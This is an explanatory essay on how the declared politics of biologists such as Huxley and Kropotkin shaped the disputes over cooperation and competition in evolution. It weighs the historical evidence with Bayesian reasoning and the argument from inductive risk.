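# How researchers' declared politics shaped scientific disputes over cooperation and competition

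## What was in dispute, and how politics can distort the weighing of evidence

Since the late nineteenth century, biologists have disagreed about how far natural selection favours cooperation among animals and how far it favours competition. Many of the people who argued hardest over this had declared politics, meaning commitments they themselves stated in print, in letters or by joining an organisation. They accused one another of letting those commitments decide the science. A historical project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science starts from a similar suspicion, that scientists writing about altruism have often been arguing about the social conflicts of their own time.

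The earliest of three long disputes was between Thomas Henry Huxley and Peter Kropotkin. Huxley, an English anatomist and Darwin's best-known public defender, published "The Struggle for Existence in Human Society" in 1888. He described nature as a war of all against all, and human morality as something people had built in opposition to it. Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist living in exile in England, replied in a series of articles beginning in 1890, which he collected in 1902 as *Mutual Aid*. He argued that mutual aid, by which he meant cooperation within a species, was a main factor of evolution. The two men disagreed about how much of the struggle in nature is between members of the same species, and about whether human ethics continues animal life or breaks with it.

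The group selection controversies began in the 1960s. Group selection is natural selection that arises because some groups survive or reproduce better than others. The British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group. George Williams and John Maynard Smith answered that selection between groups is too weak to produce much self-sacrifice, and most biologists came to agree. Supporters revived a form of the idea in the 1990s, and the argument intensified again in 2010 and 2011 in the journal *Nature*.

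In 1975 the Harvard entomologist E. O. Wilson gave the name sociobiology to the discipline that studies the evolutionary basis of social behaviour. His book of that title dealt mostly with animals but ended with a chapter on people. Within months, a group of critics including his Harvard colleagues Richard Lewontin and Stephen Jay Gould attacked it in print as a new defence of existing privilege. The scientific question was how much of human social behaviour, including differences between the sexes, has an inherited basis that selection shaped. Philip Kitcher, in *Précis of Vaulting Ambition* (online 2010), gave a less political reason why the dispute had lasted so long: scholars had failed to distinguish between several kinds of sociobiology and paid too little attention to the details of the arguments.

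### Why cooperation is a puzzle

Darwin's theory of natural selection, set out in *The Origin of Species* (1859), rests on three premises. Individuals of a species vary, offspring tend to inherit the variations, and every species produces more young than can survive. Variations that help an individual survive and breed therefore become more common. To show how many young die, Darwin cleared a patch of ground three feet by two and marked the weeds that came up. Of 357 seedlings, 295 died, most of them eaten by slugs and insects.

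Darwin used the phrase "struggle for existence" for everything an organism must overcome to survive and leave offspring, and he warned that he used it "in a large and metaphorical sense". It applies both to two hungry dogs fighting each other over food and to a plant at the edge of a desert surviving drought. Darwin thought the struggle was fiercest between members of the same species. But because the phrase covers rivals, predators and climate, two naturalists could both accept it and still picture nature very differently.

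Altruism is hard to fit into this scheme. In biology the word means behaviour that lowers the actor's own reproduction and raises another's, whatever the motive, so a sterile worker ant counts as an extreme altruist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* uses vervet monkeys to explain the difficulty. A monkey that gives an alarm call warns its neighbours but draws the predator's attention to itself, while a silent monkey benefits from others' calls without taking that risk. Vervets still give alarm calls, even though silent monkeys should leave more young and calling should therefore die out.

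In 1871 Darwin suggested that altruism could evolve because a tribe whose members sacrificed themselves for each other would defeat other tribes. The weakness of this explanation, known as group selection, is that selfish members can outbreed the others inside even the most generous group. In 1964 William Hamilton proposed a different explanation, kin selection, in which altruism spreads because it benefits relatives, who tend to carry the same genes.

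### Where politics can enter

Philosophers of science commonly follow Max Weber in dividing research into choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis and using the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, most of them think the role of values is contentious only in gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. For disputes over cooperation and competition, it helps to divide research slightly differently, into the choice of question, the standard of proof, the choice among defensible analyses and the wording of the conclusion.

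A researcher may choose a question for any reason, including a political one. An anarchist who looks for cooperation among animals has done nothing wrong. Any harm falls on the field as a whole. If nearly everyone looks for fighting, the literature will mostly describe fighting, even though each report is accurate, and someone will need to look for cooperation to correct the imbalance.

No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want far more assurance that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

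Decision theory gives an exact threshold for accepting a claim. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *A* the loss from accepting it if it is false, and *R* the loss from rejecting it if it is true. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *A* from accepting the claim and *p* × *R* from rejecting it, so accepting is better when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *R*). The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90% if wrongly accepting the claim is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

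The consequences of error affect the threshold for accepting a claim but not *p*, the probability that it is true. A critic of sociobiology who believes that a false claim about inherited inequality would do great harm may demand stronger evidence for it than for a claim about ants, so unequal standards do not prove distortion. But the potential harm is no reason to think the claim less probable. Nor may the critic set a standard that no obtainable evidence could meet, because the fear of harm would then settle the question regardless of the evidence. Soviet authorities went much further and condemned the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison, because genetics did not fit official doctrine.

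Not everyone accepts even the limited argument. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and held that to report a probability is already to accept a hypothesis about how strong the evidence is. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, have argued that science can set its thresholds by its own standards, and that bringing in social values would only weaken the justification of its results. This disagreement matters less here than it might seem to, because Rudner's argument concerns how much evidence is enough, and nobody in this exchange thinks that disliking a conclusion counts as evidence against it.

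Much of the opportunity for politics to affect findings comes when researchers choose among defensible analyses. The philosopher Heather Douglas studied experiments on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Experts disagreed about which of the same tissue samples were cancerous. They also had to choose how to extend results from high doses to low ones. One model assumes that doses below some threshold are safe, and another assumes that harm shrinks in proportion to the dose. A competent scientist could defend either. Choosing a method for reasons given in advance, or reporting the results of several, is legitimate. Running several and keeping the one with the welcome answer is distortion, which means giving evidence more or less weight because of the conclusion it favours. It is hard to catch because no single step breaks a rule. Many-analyst studies, in which independent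 teams answer one question from the same data, can show how much the possible answers vary. But *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) found that the link to ideology reported across 71 teams in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) depends on a coding error.

Politics can distort how a conclusion is worded. "Altruism", "selfish" and "mutual aid" all had moral meanings before biologists gave them technical ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* notes that scientists in the group selection debates often connect biological with moral altruism. Drawing a moral is fine if it is labelled as one. But a word distorts the evidence when it implies a claim that the data do not support, for instance when "selfish", said of a gene's effect on its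 own copies, becomes a statement about human character.

### The same evidence, weighed three ways

Under Bayes' theorem, the new odds that a claim is true are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, used this rule to define politically motivated reasoning as taking the likelihood ratio from the wishes of a political group instead of from anything that bears on the truth.

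Suppose a reader gives the claim that a species of bird regularly feeds unrelated neighbours prior odds of 1:4, a probability of 20%. A field study with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the odds to 6:4, or 60%. A second reader also starts at 20% but dislikes the conclusion, finds fault with the study and gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. That reader's odds become 2:4, or 33%.

Now take an honest sceptic who starts at 1:12, perhaps because similar claims about other birds have failed. The sceptic gives the study its full weight of 6, reaches 6:12, and also ends at 33%. One reader has misweighed the evidence and the other has not, and their stated beliefs are identical. Further independent studies of equal strength separate them:

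| Reader | Before | Weight given to each study | After one study | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fairly open | 20% | 6 | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| Dislikes the conclusion | 20% | 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Honest sceptic | 8% | 6 | 33% | 75% | 95% |

Honest readers converge, while the reader who discounts the evidence lags behind. In the short run, though, honest readers can seem to move apart. In an invented example of Kahan's, a Democrat and a Republican both give a climate study a weight of 3. The Democrat's confidence rises from 33% to 60%, enough to count as a believer, while the Republican's rises from 1% to 3%, still a doubter's level. A poll that recorded only "agree" or "disagree" would show the parties dividing.

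A weight of 2 is not necessarily distorted, because a reader might have good grounds to distrust the observer or the method whatever the result. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, raised this objection to much of the research on public opinion. They argued that people who want the truth but trust different sources can look exactly like people who are protecting a belief. To tell them apart, one has to find out whether they would have given the same study a different weight if it had come out the other way.

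### Why a bad motive does not refute a claim

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how a scientist arrives at a theory and what justifies it shows why this is a mistake. Kropotkin may have looked for cooperation among animals because he was an anarchist, but his politics have no bearing on whether the animals cooperated.

Motive does matter when a reader has to take someone's word. If an observer reports food-sharing 90% of the time when it happens and 15% of the time when it does not, the report has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.15, or 6. If an eager observer reports real food-sharing just as often but makes the false report 45% of the time, the ratio falls to 2. The reader then has a sound reason to apply the discount that the hostile reader applied out of dislike. An observer who would report food-sharing no matter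 what gives a ratio of 1, which leaves the reader's belief unchanged, so even extreme eagerness cannot make the claim less likely than it was before the report. Once other people can check the observation, the first observer's motive no longer matters.

### What a match between politics and conclusion could mean

When a researcher's science suits their politics by more than chance, there are three possible explanations. The politics may have shaped the science. The science may have shaped the politics, as when someone who has watched animals cooperate for years comes to think that people could manage with less government. Or some other factor, such as training or field site, may have shaped both. Darwin wrote that in the Arctic, on snow-capped summits and in deserts, the struggle for life is "almost exclusively with the elements", so a naturalist who trained in a cold, thinly populated country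 might see little rivalry between animals and people depending heavily on one another, and draw both biological and political conclusions from that experience.

Dates help to choose between these explanations, and so does comparing researchers who shared the same politics but worked in different places. Sometimes a researcher's politics and scientific views don't match in the first place. Michael Bartholomew, in *The Raven*'s *Evolution and Ideology* (1994), compared Darwin and Huxley, both liberals, with the socialist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin. The two liberals disagreed about the origin of ethics. Wallace, whose politics might suggest a preference for theories of cooperation, defended natural selection more firmly than Darwin did in later life. *The Raven* was an anarchist journal, and its readers might have preferred a simpler account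 in which Darwin's theory was a product of capitalism.

There is little doubt that politics influences scientists. Elliott Sober, in *Evidence and Value Freedom*, listed the idea that ethical and political values do not influence them among "two absurdities". It is harder to establish how much politics changed the way they weighed evidence. Only a controlled test isolates that effect directly, and nobody can run one on historical figures such as Huxley. Historians and scientists have therefore also had to rely on several other kinds of evidence, each of which can miss different things.

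| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Published texts and private papers, such as Kropotkin's letters | What someone believed, and whether the politics or the biology reached paper first | How the same person would have judged with different politics |
| Field observation | Whether animals in one place behave as a naturalist reported | How common the behaviour is elsewhere |
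| Models and laboratory experiments | The conditions under which cooperation can spread | How often those conditions hold in the wild |
| Biographies and surveys | Whether politics and scientific position go together across many people | Which of them caused the other |
| Archives and interviews | What the participants did and told each other out of public view | Whether their science was right |
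| Reanalysed data | Whether a result survives other defensible methods | Why the original analyst chose one method |
| Controlled tests | Whether people weigh the same evidence differently when only its conclusion changes | Whether that happened in a particular historical case |

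## Published texts and letters: Huxley and Kropotkin

Huxley and Kropotkin argued in a London monthly, *The Nineteenth Century*. Both wrote for general readers, and both discussed animals before drawing conclusions about human society.

### Huxley's essay

In *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society* (1888), Huxley judged nature as we judge one another and concluded that it is "neither moral nor immoral, but non-moral". He argued that a deer's body is well made for escaping a wolf, and the wolf's is equally well made for catching the deer. If the deer is evidence of a kind designer, the wolf must be evidence of a cruel one, so the two cancel out.

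Some evolutionists took comfort in the idea that the struggle for existence leads to perfection. Huxley replied that Eohippus, a small ancestor of the horse, gets no compensation for its sufferings when a descendant wins the Derby. He added that evolution does not always lead upwards, since if the earth was cooling, as physicists then believed, the last survivors would be the simple organisms of the polar ice. His most famous line comes from this discussion: to a moralist, the animal world is "on about the same level as a gladiator's show". He rejected both Schopenhauer's pessimism and Leibniz's optimism.

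Huxley allowed that human society is, strictly speaking, part of nature, but he set it apart because it has a moral purpose. He supposed that early people lived in a continual free fight, except within the family. In his view, society began when some of them made peace, and the best society is the one that most strictly limits the war of individual against individual.

Huxley argued that peace does not end the struggle, because people at peace multiply. He imagined an Atlantis of perfectly virtuous citizens who grow exactly as much food as they need. If there were ten more people, somebody would have to go short, however good everyone was. This is the reasoning of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who held that population tends to outgrow its food supply. Huxley applied it to Britain, which had 36 million people, gained more than 300,000 a year and grew less than half its own food. Britain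 paid for the rest by selling manufactured goods, so it had to compete with other industrial nations.

Huxley argued that Britain could compete only by making better and cheaper goods than its rivals, which limited how far wages could rise. But workers on very low wages sank into hunger, overcrowding and disease, and a country full of such people would not stay stable for long. He therefore wanted better drains, public baths and libraries, elementary schools that taught drawing and science, and evening classes for artisans. If decent wages meant defeat in trade, he would still choose them and "starve like men", though he doubted it would come to that.

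### The politics of the essay

Huxley said openly that he leaned towards the individualists, the laissez-faire school that wanted to confine the state to justice and defence, but he disagreed with them at length. He argued that a man who burns down his own house harms only himself if he lives ten miles from anyone, but endangers his neighbours if he lives in a street. He thought an ignorant person in a crowded manufacturing country was similarly a burden on others, so it was fair to fund education through taxes. He still wanted central government to leave trade instruction to the towns, which should tax themselves for it. A government department should check only that their schemes really were technical education.

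Huxley was harsher towards radicals. He argued that no "fiddle-faddling with the distribution of wealth" would save a society whose numbers grew without limit, and that anarchy meant starting the brute struggle again. Kropotkin, an anarchist who had recently settled in England, almost certainly noticed the remark about anarchy.

Huxley granted that the competition of man against man and nation against nation might shock the moral sense, but he expected it to last as long as population grew. He never argued that competition is good because it is natural. His politics depended much more on Malthus than on his comparison of nature to a gladiators' show. If population must outrun food, redistribution cannot cure poverty, and schools and drains are about the most that a reformer can offer. Huxley gave figures for the growth of the British population but none to show that the food supply could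 not keep up, and he himself said that the country had grown enormously rich while its population was rising. A preference for moderate reform might explain why he accepted Malthus so readily, but so might his admiration for Darwin, who had built natural selection on the same argument.

Huxley's essay contains little zoological evidence. A wolf killing a deer is no evidence of how wolves treat other wolves, and Huxley described no observed case of struggle between animals of the same species. He based his claim of a free fight among early humans on prehistoric remains that he himself called imperfect.

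Huxley carried the same position into "Evolution and Ethics", his 1893 Romanes Lecture at Oxford. He argued that humans had survived by the methods of "ape and tiger" and that civilised people had to work against them. In 1894, when he reprinted the 1888 essay, he added a note saying that it contained the lecture's argument in brief. Ruth Kinna, a historian of anarchist thought, records in *Kropotkin and Huxley* that the lecture amazed contemporaries, who took it for a return to theology. Kropotkin made a similar complaint in 1904, arguing that if nature teaches only evil, Huxley must suppose that our idea of goodness comes from outside nature.

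### Kropotkin's reply

Kropotkin published eight articles between 1890 and 1896, two on animals and six on human societies from tribes to modern workers. He turned them into a book, *Mutual Aid* (1902), in which he adopted Darwin's wide sense of "struggle for existence". He distinguished the direct fight between individuals for food and safety from the often collective struggle against cold, drought and enemies. For example, defeating a neighbour does not help an animal caught in a blizzard, but staying close to it may help a good deal.

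Kropotkin accepted that there was some real competition for food within every species, at least at certain periods, but he questioned how much. Darwin had headed one passage of the *Origin* with the claim that the struggle is most severe within a species. Kropotkin went through the passage and found five examples of competition between closely related species, one of them now doubtful, and none between individuals of the same species. This was a good criticism, because Darwin had assumed more than he had shown on a central point.

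Kropotkin thought that Darwin had relied on Malthus's arithmetic to argue that animals must compete, since more are born than can survive. He answered that most die before they have a chance to compete. He described villages in south-eastern Russia where people had plenty to eat and the yearly birth rate was 60 per thousand, yet the population had not grown in eighty years. The villages had no sanitation, a third of babies died within six months, and only about 17 children in 100 reached the age of twenty. Similarly, predators eat eggs, floods destroy nests, and a sudden frost can reduce thousands of mice to a handful. Horses on the steppe east of Lake Baikal died in early spring because they could not reach the grass under the snow and ice, although the land held enough food for five or ten times as many.

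These examples show that animals can die in great numbers without a contest, but not that the deaths are random. If some horses dig through snow better than others, they will leave more foals even though no horse has taken another's food, and that is enough for natural selection. Kropotkin partly saw this. He agreed that hard winters select for endurance, but denied that this could lead to progress, because the survivors emerge in broken health. Their broken health matters to evolution only if their descendants inherit it, an assumption he later defended at length.

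Kropotkin's animal examples vary widely in quality. One of the best comes from the Swiss entomologist Auguste Forel, who had seen a well-fed ant bring up food from its crop for any hungry nestmate that begged. Kropotkin also described pelicans that form a half-circle in a bay and paddle towards the shore, trapping the fish in front of them. One of the weakest comes from the Brighton Aquarium, where in 1882 he spent an hour watching horseshoe crabs push at one that had fallen on its back. He took this for a rescue, and said he could no longer doubt an old report of crabs posting sentries to guard companions that were shedding their shells. He also thought that migrating birds "evidently discuss the particulars of the journey".

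Kropotkin admitted that it would be extremely difficult to estimate, even roughly, how common mutual aid is compared with struggle. A few lines later he concluded that mutual aid "most probably has a far greater importance" in evolution. He based this conclusion on the claim that the social species are the most successful and the most intelligent, which his collection of cases cannot support. If mutual aid were widespread but only a minor factor in evolution, a hard-working reader of natural histories could still have filled two chapters with examples. The likelihood ratio of the examples is therefore close to 1 when comparing mutual aid as a major factor with mutual aid as a minor one. They are much stronger evidence for the modest claim that cooperation is common.

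Kropotkin also treated cases that fit his argument differently from those that didn't. He took sociability to be natural in the species that showed it, but often blamed humans when a species was solitary. He thought it very probable that, with a few exceptions, birds and mammals that now live alone had lived in societies before people hunted them or destroyed their food. He believed that gorillas were solitary and explained this away by calling them probably the remnant of a once larger and more sociable population. Gorillas in fact live in groups, so there was no exception to explain. This is distortion in the sense used here, and readers can see it in the published text without knowing his letters.

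### Whether Kropotkin described Huxley fairly

In the harshest passage of *Mutual Aid*, Kropotkin accuses "the numberless followers of Darwin" of imagining a world of "half-starved individuals, thirsting for one another's blood", and of turning pitiless struggle into a principle to which humans must submit. He then offers Huxley as an example of how even the ablest of them had gone wrong. Kinna, in *Kropotkin's Theory of Mutual Aid in Historical Context* (1995), quotes the passage with Huxley's name inserted as its subject, which makes the attack more personal than it is in the book.

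Kropotkin then quoted Huxley on the gladiators and on the free fight among early humans. The quotations represent Huxley's view of animals and prehistory well enough, but Kropotkin did not explain in that chapter that Huxley wanted society to restrain the struggle. A reader who knew only *Mutual Aid* could easily have thought that Huxley recommended it. The charge that Huxley told people to submit has some basis, since he thought competition would continue as long as population grew, but he never called it a model to follow.

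Kropotkin came closer to the real disagreement in a note to his second chapter, where he quoted Huxley's statement that the first people to make peace had created society, and answered that society is older than humanity. He was right, because monkeys and apes lived in groups long before people existed. According to Kinna, Kropotkin later corrected his picture of Huxley and acknowledged Huxley's wider ethical concerns, whereas several modern writers went further than Kropotkin ever had and portrayed Huxley as a defender of unrestrained laissez-faire.

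*Kropotkin and the scientific community in England in the 1870s and 80s*, an article on the anarchist website Libcom, reports that Huxley refused to sign a petition on Kropotkin's behalf because he disliked Kropotkin's politics. The story shows how Huxley felt about anarchists, but not how he weighed evidence on animals.

### Which came first

If Kropotkin's biology came before his anarchism, his anarchism cannot have produced it. The main dates are these:

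| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1862–1867 | Kropotkin serves as an officer in Siberia and explores it |
| 1874 | The date Kinna gives for his conversion to anarchism |
| August 1879 | In a letter to the birth-control campaigner Paul Robin, he blames poverty on economic organisation and not on numbers |
| January 1880 | The zoologist Karl Kessler lectures to Russian naturalists on mutual aid as a law of nature |
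| Until 1886 | In prison at Clairvaux in France, Kropotkin reads Kessler's lecture and begins to plan his own work |
| 1887 | He publishes an argument against Malthus in "The Scientific Bases of Anarchy" |
| February 1888 | Huxley publishes "The Struggle for Existence" |
| September 1890 | Kropotkin publishes the first article on mutual aid |
| 1902 | The articles appear as *Mutual Aid* |
| 1910–1919 | He defends the inheritance of acquired characters |

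The historian Daniel Todes has argued that Kropotkin's interest in mutual aid was older than his politics and independent of them, because he went to Siberia before he became an anarchist. That order of events is certain. But Kropotkin described looking for competition in Siberia and seldom finding it in *Mutual Aid*, published decades later, when he had long been an anarchist. His late recollection is weaker evidence than a note made at the time.

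Kropotkin published his political objections to Malthus before his biological ones. He wanted small communities that would share goods according to need without central administration, and Kinna points out that this could work only if there was enough for everyone. Malthus said there never would be. Kropotkin rejected Malthus's view on economic grounds in 1879 and again in 1887, when he argued that denser populations produce food at an increasing rate. Three years later he told zoologists that Malthus was wrong about animals as well. He therefore had a reason to want that result before he published any zoological evidence for it.

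### What Kinna found in the letters

Kinna believes that the theory of mutual aid was primarily political. She argues that Kropotkin developed it to revive an anarchist movement that was losing ground, first to Marxist parties and later to a fashion for Nietzsche's individualism. But many of his letters complaining about the movement date from 1901 to 1905, more than a decade after his two articles on animals appeared in 1890. Her explanation therefore fits the later work better than it fits the original zoology.

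Kinna's evidence includes Kropotkin's treatment of Nikolai Severtsov, a Russian zoologist who had supported Kessler. She observes that Kropotkin admitted in his memoirs that Severtsov's reports on mutual support were "sketchy", yet in *Mutual Aid* called his observations "conclusive". The two words appear to describe different evidence, so this is not a clear case of exaggeration. In the memoirs, Kropotkin regretted that Severtsov hated writing, so that his general remarks on mutual support survived only as a couple of lines in the report of a meeting. In *Mutual Aid*, "conclusive" refers to an observation of white-tailed eagles. Severtsov saw an eagle circle for half an hour and then cry out. Others joined it until there were nine or ten, and that afternoon he found them gathered round a dead horse.

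"Conclusive" is still too strong a word for the observation of the eagles. Each bird might have watched its neighbours and followed any that found food, with none intending to share. Kropotkin raised this objection himself. He answered that the eagles had assembled before they came down to feed, and that Severtsov later saw them gather round carcasses again, with some keeping watch while others ate. Kropotkin overrated the observation, but he gave readers enough information to disagree with him.

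In November 1895 Kropotkin wrote to Max Nettlau, a historian of anarchism, that he wanted "to show the incredible [...] amount of mutual aid support among workers" during strikes. He asked Nettlau for material on what strikers suffered. The letter shows that he had reached his conclusion before he had the evidence and asked for only one kind of evidence. Someone who wanted to find out how far workers support each other would also have asked about strikes that collapsed because workers went back. The request weakens the argument of his chapters on modern society, which he published as articles the following year. It has little bearing on his discussion of ants and pelicans, which he wrote five years earlier.

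In his most quoted letter, written to his Swiss comrade James Guillaume in June 1903, Kropotkin said that *Mutual Aid* showed what a powerful tool of investigation anarchism was, and he called mutual aid "the legitimate child of anarchy". In Kinna's translation he also spoke of "the anarchist hypothesis in the language of science", which sounds as if he had presented a political creed as biology. But in the French he wrote of "l'inspiration anarchiste" and then restated it as "l'hypothèse anarchiste en parlant le langage de la science", which could simply mean that "hypothesis" is the scientific word for that inspiration. On that reading, he was admitting that his politics had guided his choice of question, which is legitimate, but not that they had determined his answer.

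Kinna worked through Kropotkin's correspondence in Amsterdam, looking for political aims. The evidence here on Huxley comes mainly from what he chose to publish, which limits any comparison between the two men. A similar search of Huxley's letters might make him look more partisan too.

### Why Kropotkin needed Lamarck

From 1910 Kropotkin wrote another series for the same magazine, defending the inheritance of acquired characters. This is the idea, linked to the French naturalist Lamarck, that changes an organism undergoes in life pass to its offspring. His main opponent, the German biologist August Weismann, held that heredity runs only through the cells that produce eggs and sperm, so offspring do not inherit what a parent's muscles or habits gain during its life.

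Kropotkin had come to see Malthus as the main obstacle to his theory. In 1910 he wrote that many biologists hesitated to recognise mutual aid because it seemed to contradict the Malthusian struggle on which they thought Darwinism rested. The inheritance of acquired characters gave him a way to explain adaptation without that struggle. A useful new feature that appears by accident in a few individuals can spread only if they leave more descendants than the others, which puts members of the species in competition even if they never meet. But if a drier climate alters every plant in a district in the same way, and the seedlings inherit the change, the whole population adapts together and no plant has to displace another. Kropotkin drew this conclusion at the end of *The Direct Action of Environment and Evolution* (1919), where he wrote that the direct action of the environment removed the supposed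 need for "a competition to the knife" between all the individuals of a species.

Kropotkin also needed the inheritance of acquired characteristics for his ethics. As Kinna reconstructs the theory, animals begin with an instinct to cooperate, and practicing cooperation produces habits, rules and moral feelings. If descendants inherit these habits, a society that changes its institutions will in time change its people, and a bad society will make them worse. Kropotkin could then argue against Marxists that progress was not inevitable and depended on action, and against Huxley that morality had developed continuously from nature. Weismann's account of heredity threatened both arguments because it ruled out this kind of inheritance.

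Like Kropotkin, many evolutionists remained attached to Lamarck before modern genetics, according to *Formulating an Anarchist Sociology*, a study of Kropotkin's debt to the philosopher Herbert Spencer. Kropotkin could also quote Darwin, who in later life gave more weight to the direct effects of the environment. Kropotkin cited experiments in which plants grown in unusually dry or cold conditions took on the features of desert or arctic species. Such experiments show that individual plants can adjust, but to show inheritance, an experimenter must return the offspring to the old conditions and find that they keep the new features.

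Kropotkin claimed some support that he did not have. He listed the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen among biologists who had come round to his view, because Johannsen had written that without inherited variations selection "would have no hereditary influence". Weismann could have agreed with that. Selection does need inherited variation, and the dispute was about whether changes acquired during life are a source of it. Kropotkin also accused Weismann of letting considerations from outside biology interfere with his science, and suggested that others overrated natural selection because of their "sociological or super-natural" views. He did not apply the same suspicion to himself, though no one in the dispute had a more obvious political stake in the answer. Later genetics contradicted his view that acquired changes can be inherited.

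### Gould's defence

Stephen Jay Gould admitted that he had long thought of Kropotkin as well meaning but daft, a thinker who let hope get in the way of analysis. A 1987 article by Todes changed his mind. It showed that Kropotkin belonged to a Russian school of naturalists who accepted evolution but rejected Malthus, and that the position English readers had taken for a personal quirk was standard in that school. In *Kropotkin Was No Crackpot* (1997), Gould concluded that Kropotkin was right in his basic argument that the struggle for existence takes many forms, in some of which individuals do best by cooperating. He added that if Kropotkin overstated cooperation, most Darwinists in western Europe had overstated competition just as much.

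Gould acknowledged that belonging to a school of thought did not make Kropotkin more correct, though his own left-wing politics and part in the sociobiology dispute might have inclined him to sympathise. He criticised Kropotkin for sometimes writing as if selection favours whatever benefits the species, when Darwin's theory requires a benefit to the individual, and for finding in nature the very kindness he hoped to see in society. Gould recommended being doubly suspicious of any claim about nature that makes us feel good or feeds our prejudices. But he thought the Siberian landscape may have partly shaped Kropotkin's politics, since Kropotkin had seen it before he became a radical.

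Michael Bartholomew, comparing Victorian naturalists in *The Raven*, argues that ideology was strongest in Kropotkin and Huxley because their evidence was thinnest. That is a fair description of what each wrote about early humans and how society should be organized, but it is less fair to Kropotkin's chapters on animals, which contain many sound observations by other naturalists along with the doubtful ones.

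Later biologists kept Kropotkin's claim that cooperation is common and that natural selection can produce it. They gave up the inheritance of acquired characters and, in most cases, the idea that animals behave for the good of the species. They also explained his best example, ants feeding one another, differently. Ants in a nest are usually close relatives, so Hamilton's theory of kin selection can explain why they share food. Ants also fight members of their own species from neighboring nests. Kropotkin had noticed and regretted that their social instincts hardly extend beyond the nest, and kin selection accounts for this limit too.

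## Field observation: Siberia, the Arctic and the Scottish moors

Kropotkin's anarchism could explain why he found so much cooperation in nature, but so could his five years in Siberia, where animals may have had less reason to compete. If naturalists disagreed because they had worked in different places, much of what their opponents called ideology was honest reporting from a limited sample.

### Crowded tropics and empty Siberia

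Daniel Todes made the fullest case for this explanation in *Darwin without Malthus* (1989), where he traced the Russian criticism of Darwin to the country's political economy and also to its land and climate. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after travelling in the tropics, and both credited Malthus. Gould, who took up Todes's argument, pointed out that the tropics hold more species than any other region, so naturalists who had worked there would find Malthus easy to believe. Darwin compared nature to a surface with ten thousand wedges hammered tightly into it, where a new wedge can enter only by forcing another out. Russia's population was tiny compared with its land, and Todes thought that seeing it as straining the food supply "required quite a leap of imagination".

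Kropotkin described how weather killed animals in northern Asia. Snowstorms returned every May, when the trees were already in blossom. Frosts in July and August destroyed insects and the second broods of birds, and monsoon rains flooded areas as large as European states. Early in October, snow could cover a territory the size of France and Germany and kill grazing animals by the thousand. Where weather keeps numbers far below what the food could support, an animal gains little by driving a neighbour away from food. Darwin and Kropotkin could both have described the places they knew accurately and erred only in generalising from them.

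Kropotkin said that he had seldom found competition even where animals were abundant, such as on lakes where millions of birds bred and along the Amur and Usuri rivers. If crowding produces competition, he should have seen it there. It may have been rare, or he may have been unable to recognise it, because competition for food seldom looks like a fight. If one duck eats most of the weed in a pond and another lays fewer eggs as a result, a passing traveller sees two ducks feeding peacefully. To detect the competition, someone would have to remove some of the ducks and see whether the rest did better.

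It is also easy to mistake other behavior for cooperation. Kropotkin saw tens of thousands of deer gather from an immense territory to cross the Amur at its narrowest point before the deep snow came, and he counted this as mutual aid. But the deer would have gathered at the same place even if each had ignored the others and only wanted the shortest swim.

Kropotkin said that he and his companion, the zoologist Polyakov, had just read the *Origin* and were looking for competition. Their failure to find it is more believable if they expected to, but the only evidence here that they did is his own late recollection.

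The contrast between the tropics and Siberia also has exceptions. Darwin spent much of the *Beagle* voyage in Patagonia, Chile and Tierra del Fuego, which are neither tropical nor crowded. Henry Walter Bates spent eleven years collecting in the Amazon, which on this account should have made him a firm believer in competition. But according to Kropotkin, Bates heard his plan for a reply to Huxley and said, "Yes, certainly; that is true Darwinism." Bates promised a letter for publication but died before the articles were finished, so Kropotkin is the only source for the remark.

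### Kessler's lecture

Karl Kessler, dean of St Petersburg University, gave the lecture in January 1880 that set Kropotkin to work on mutual aid. He protested, as a zoologist "of old standing", that people had borrowed the struggle for existence from his science and exaggerated it. He argued that every organism has two basic needs, to feed and to reproduce. The need for food brings animals into conflict, while the need to reproduce brings them together, and the more they keep together, the better they can support each other. His examples were burying beetles, birds and some mammals. He did not deny the struggle, but he thought mutual support mattered much more to the progress of the animal kingdom, and especially of humans.

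*The Darwinian Rhetoric of Science in Petr Kropotkin's Mutual Aid* (Nicolosi, 2020) quotes Todes's summary of Kessler's theory. In this theory, animals that help each other live longer and have more resources, which gives the environment more opportunity to change them directly and so create new forms. Mutual aid then makes the new forms more likely to prosper. It does not work mainly by helping some individuals outbreed others.

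Severtsov, whose observations of eagles Kropotkin later used, supported Kessler by comparing species. He said that some falcons were superbly built for robbery but in decline, while falcons that helped one another were thriving. Ducks were poorly built but sociable, and had spread almost everywhere. Such comparisons are weak evidence because ducks differ from falcons in many ways besides sociability. For instance, ducks eat lower in the food chain, and a habitat can support more plant-eaters than predators.

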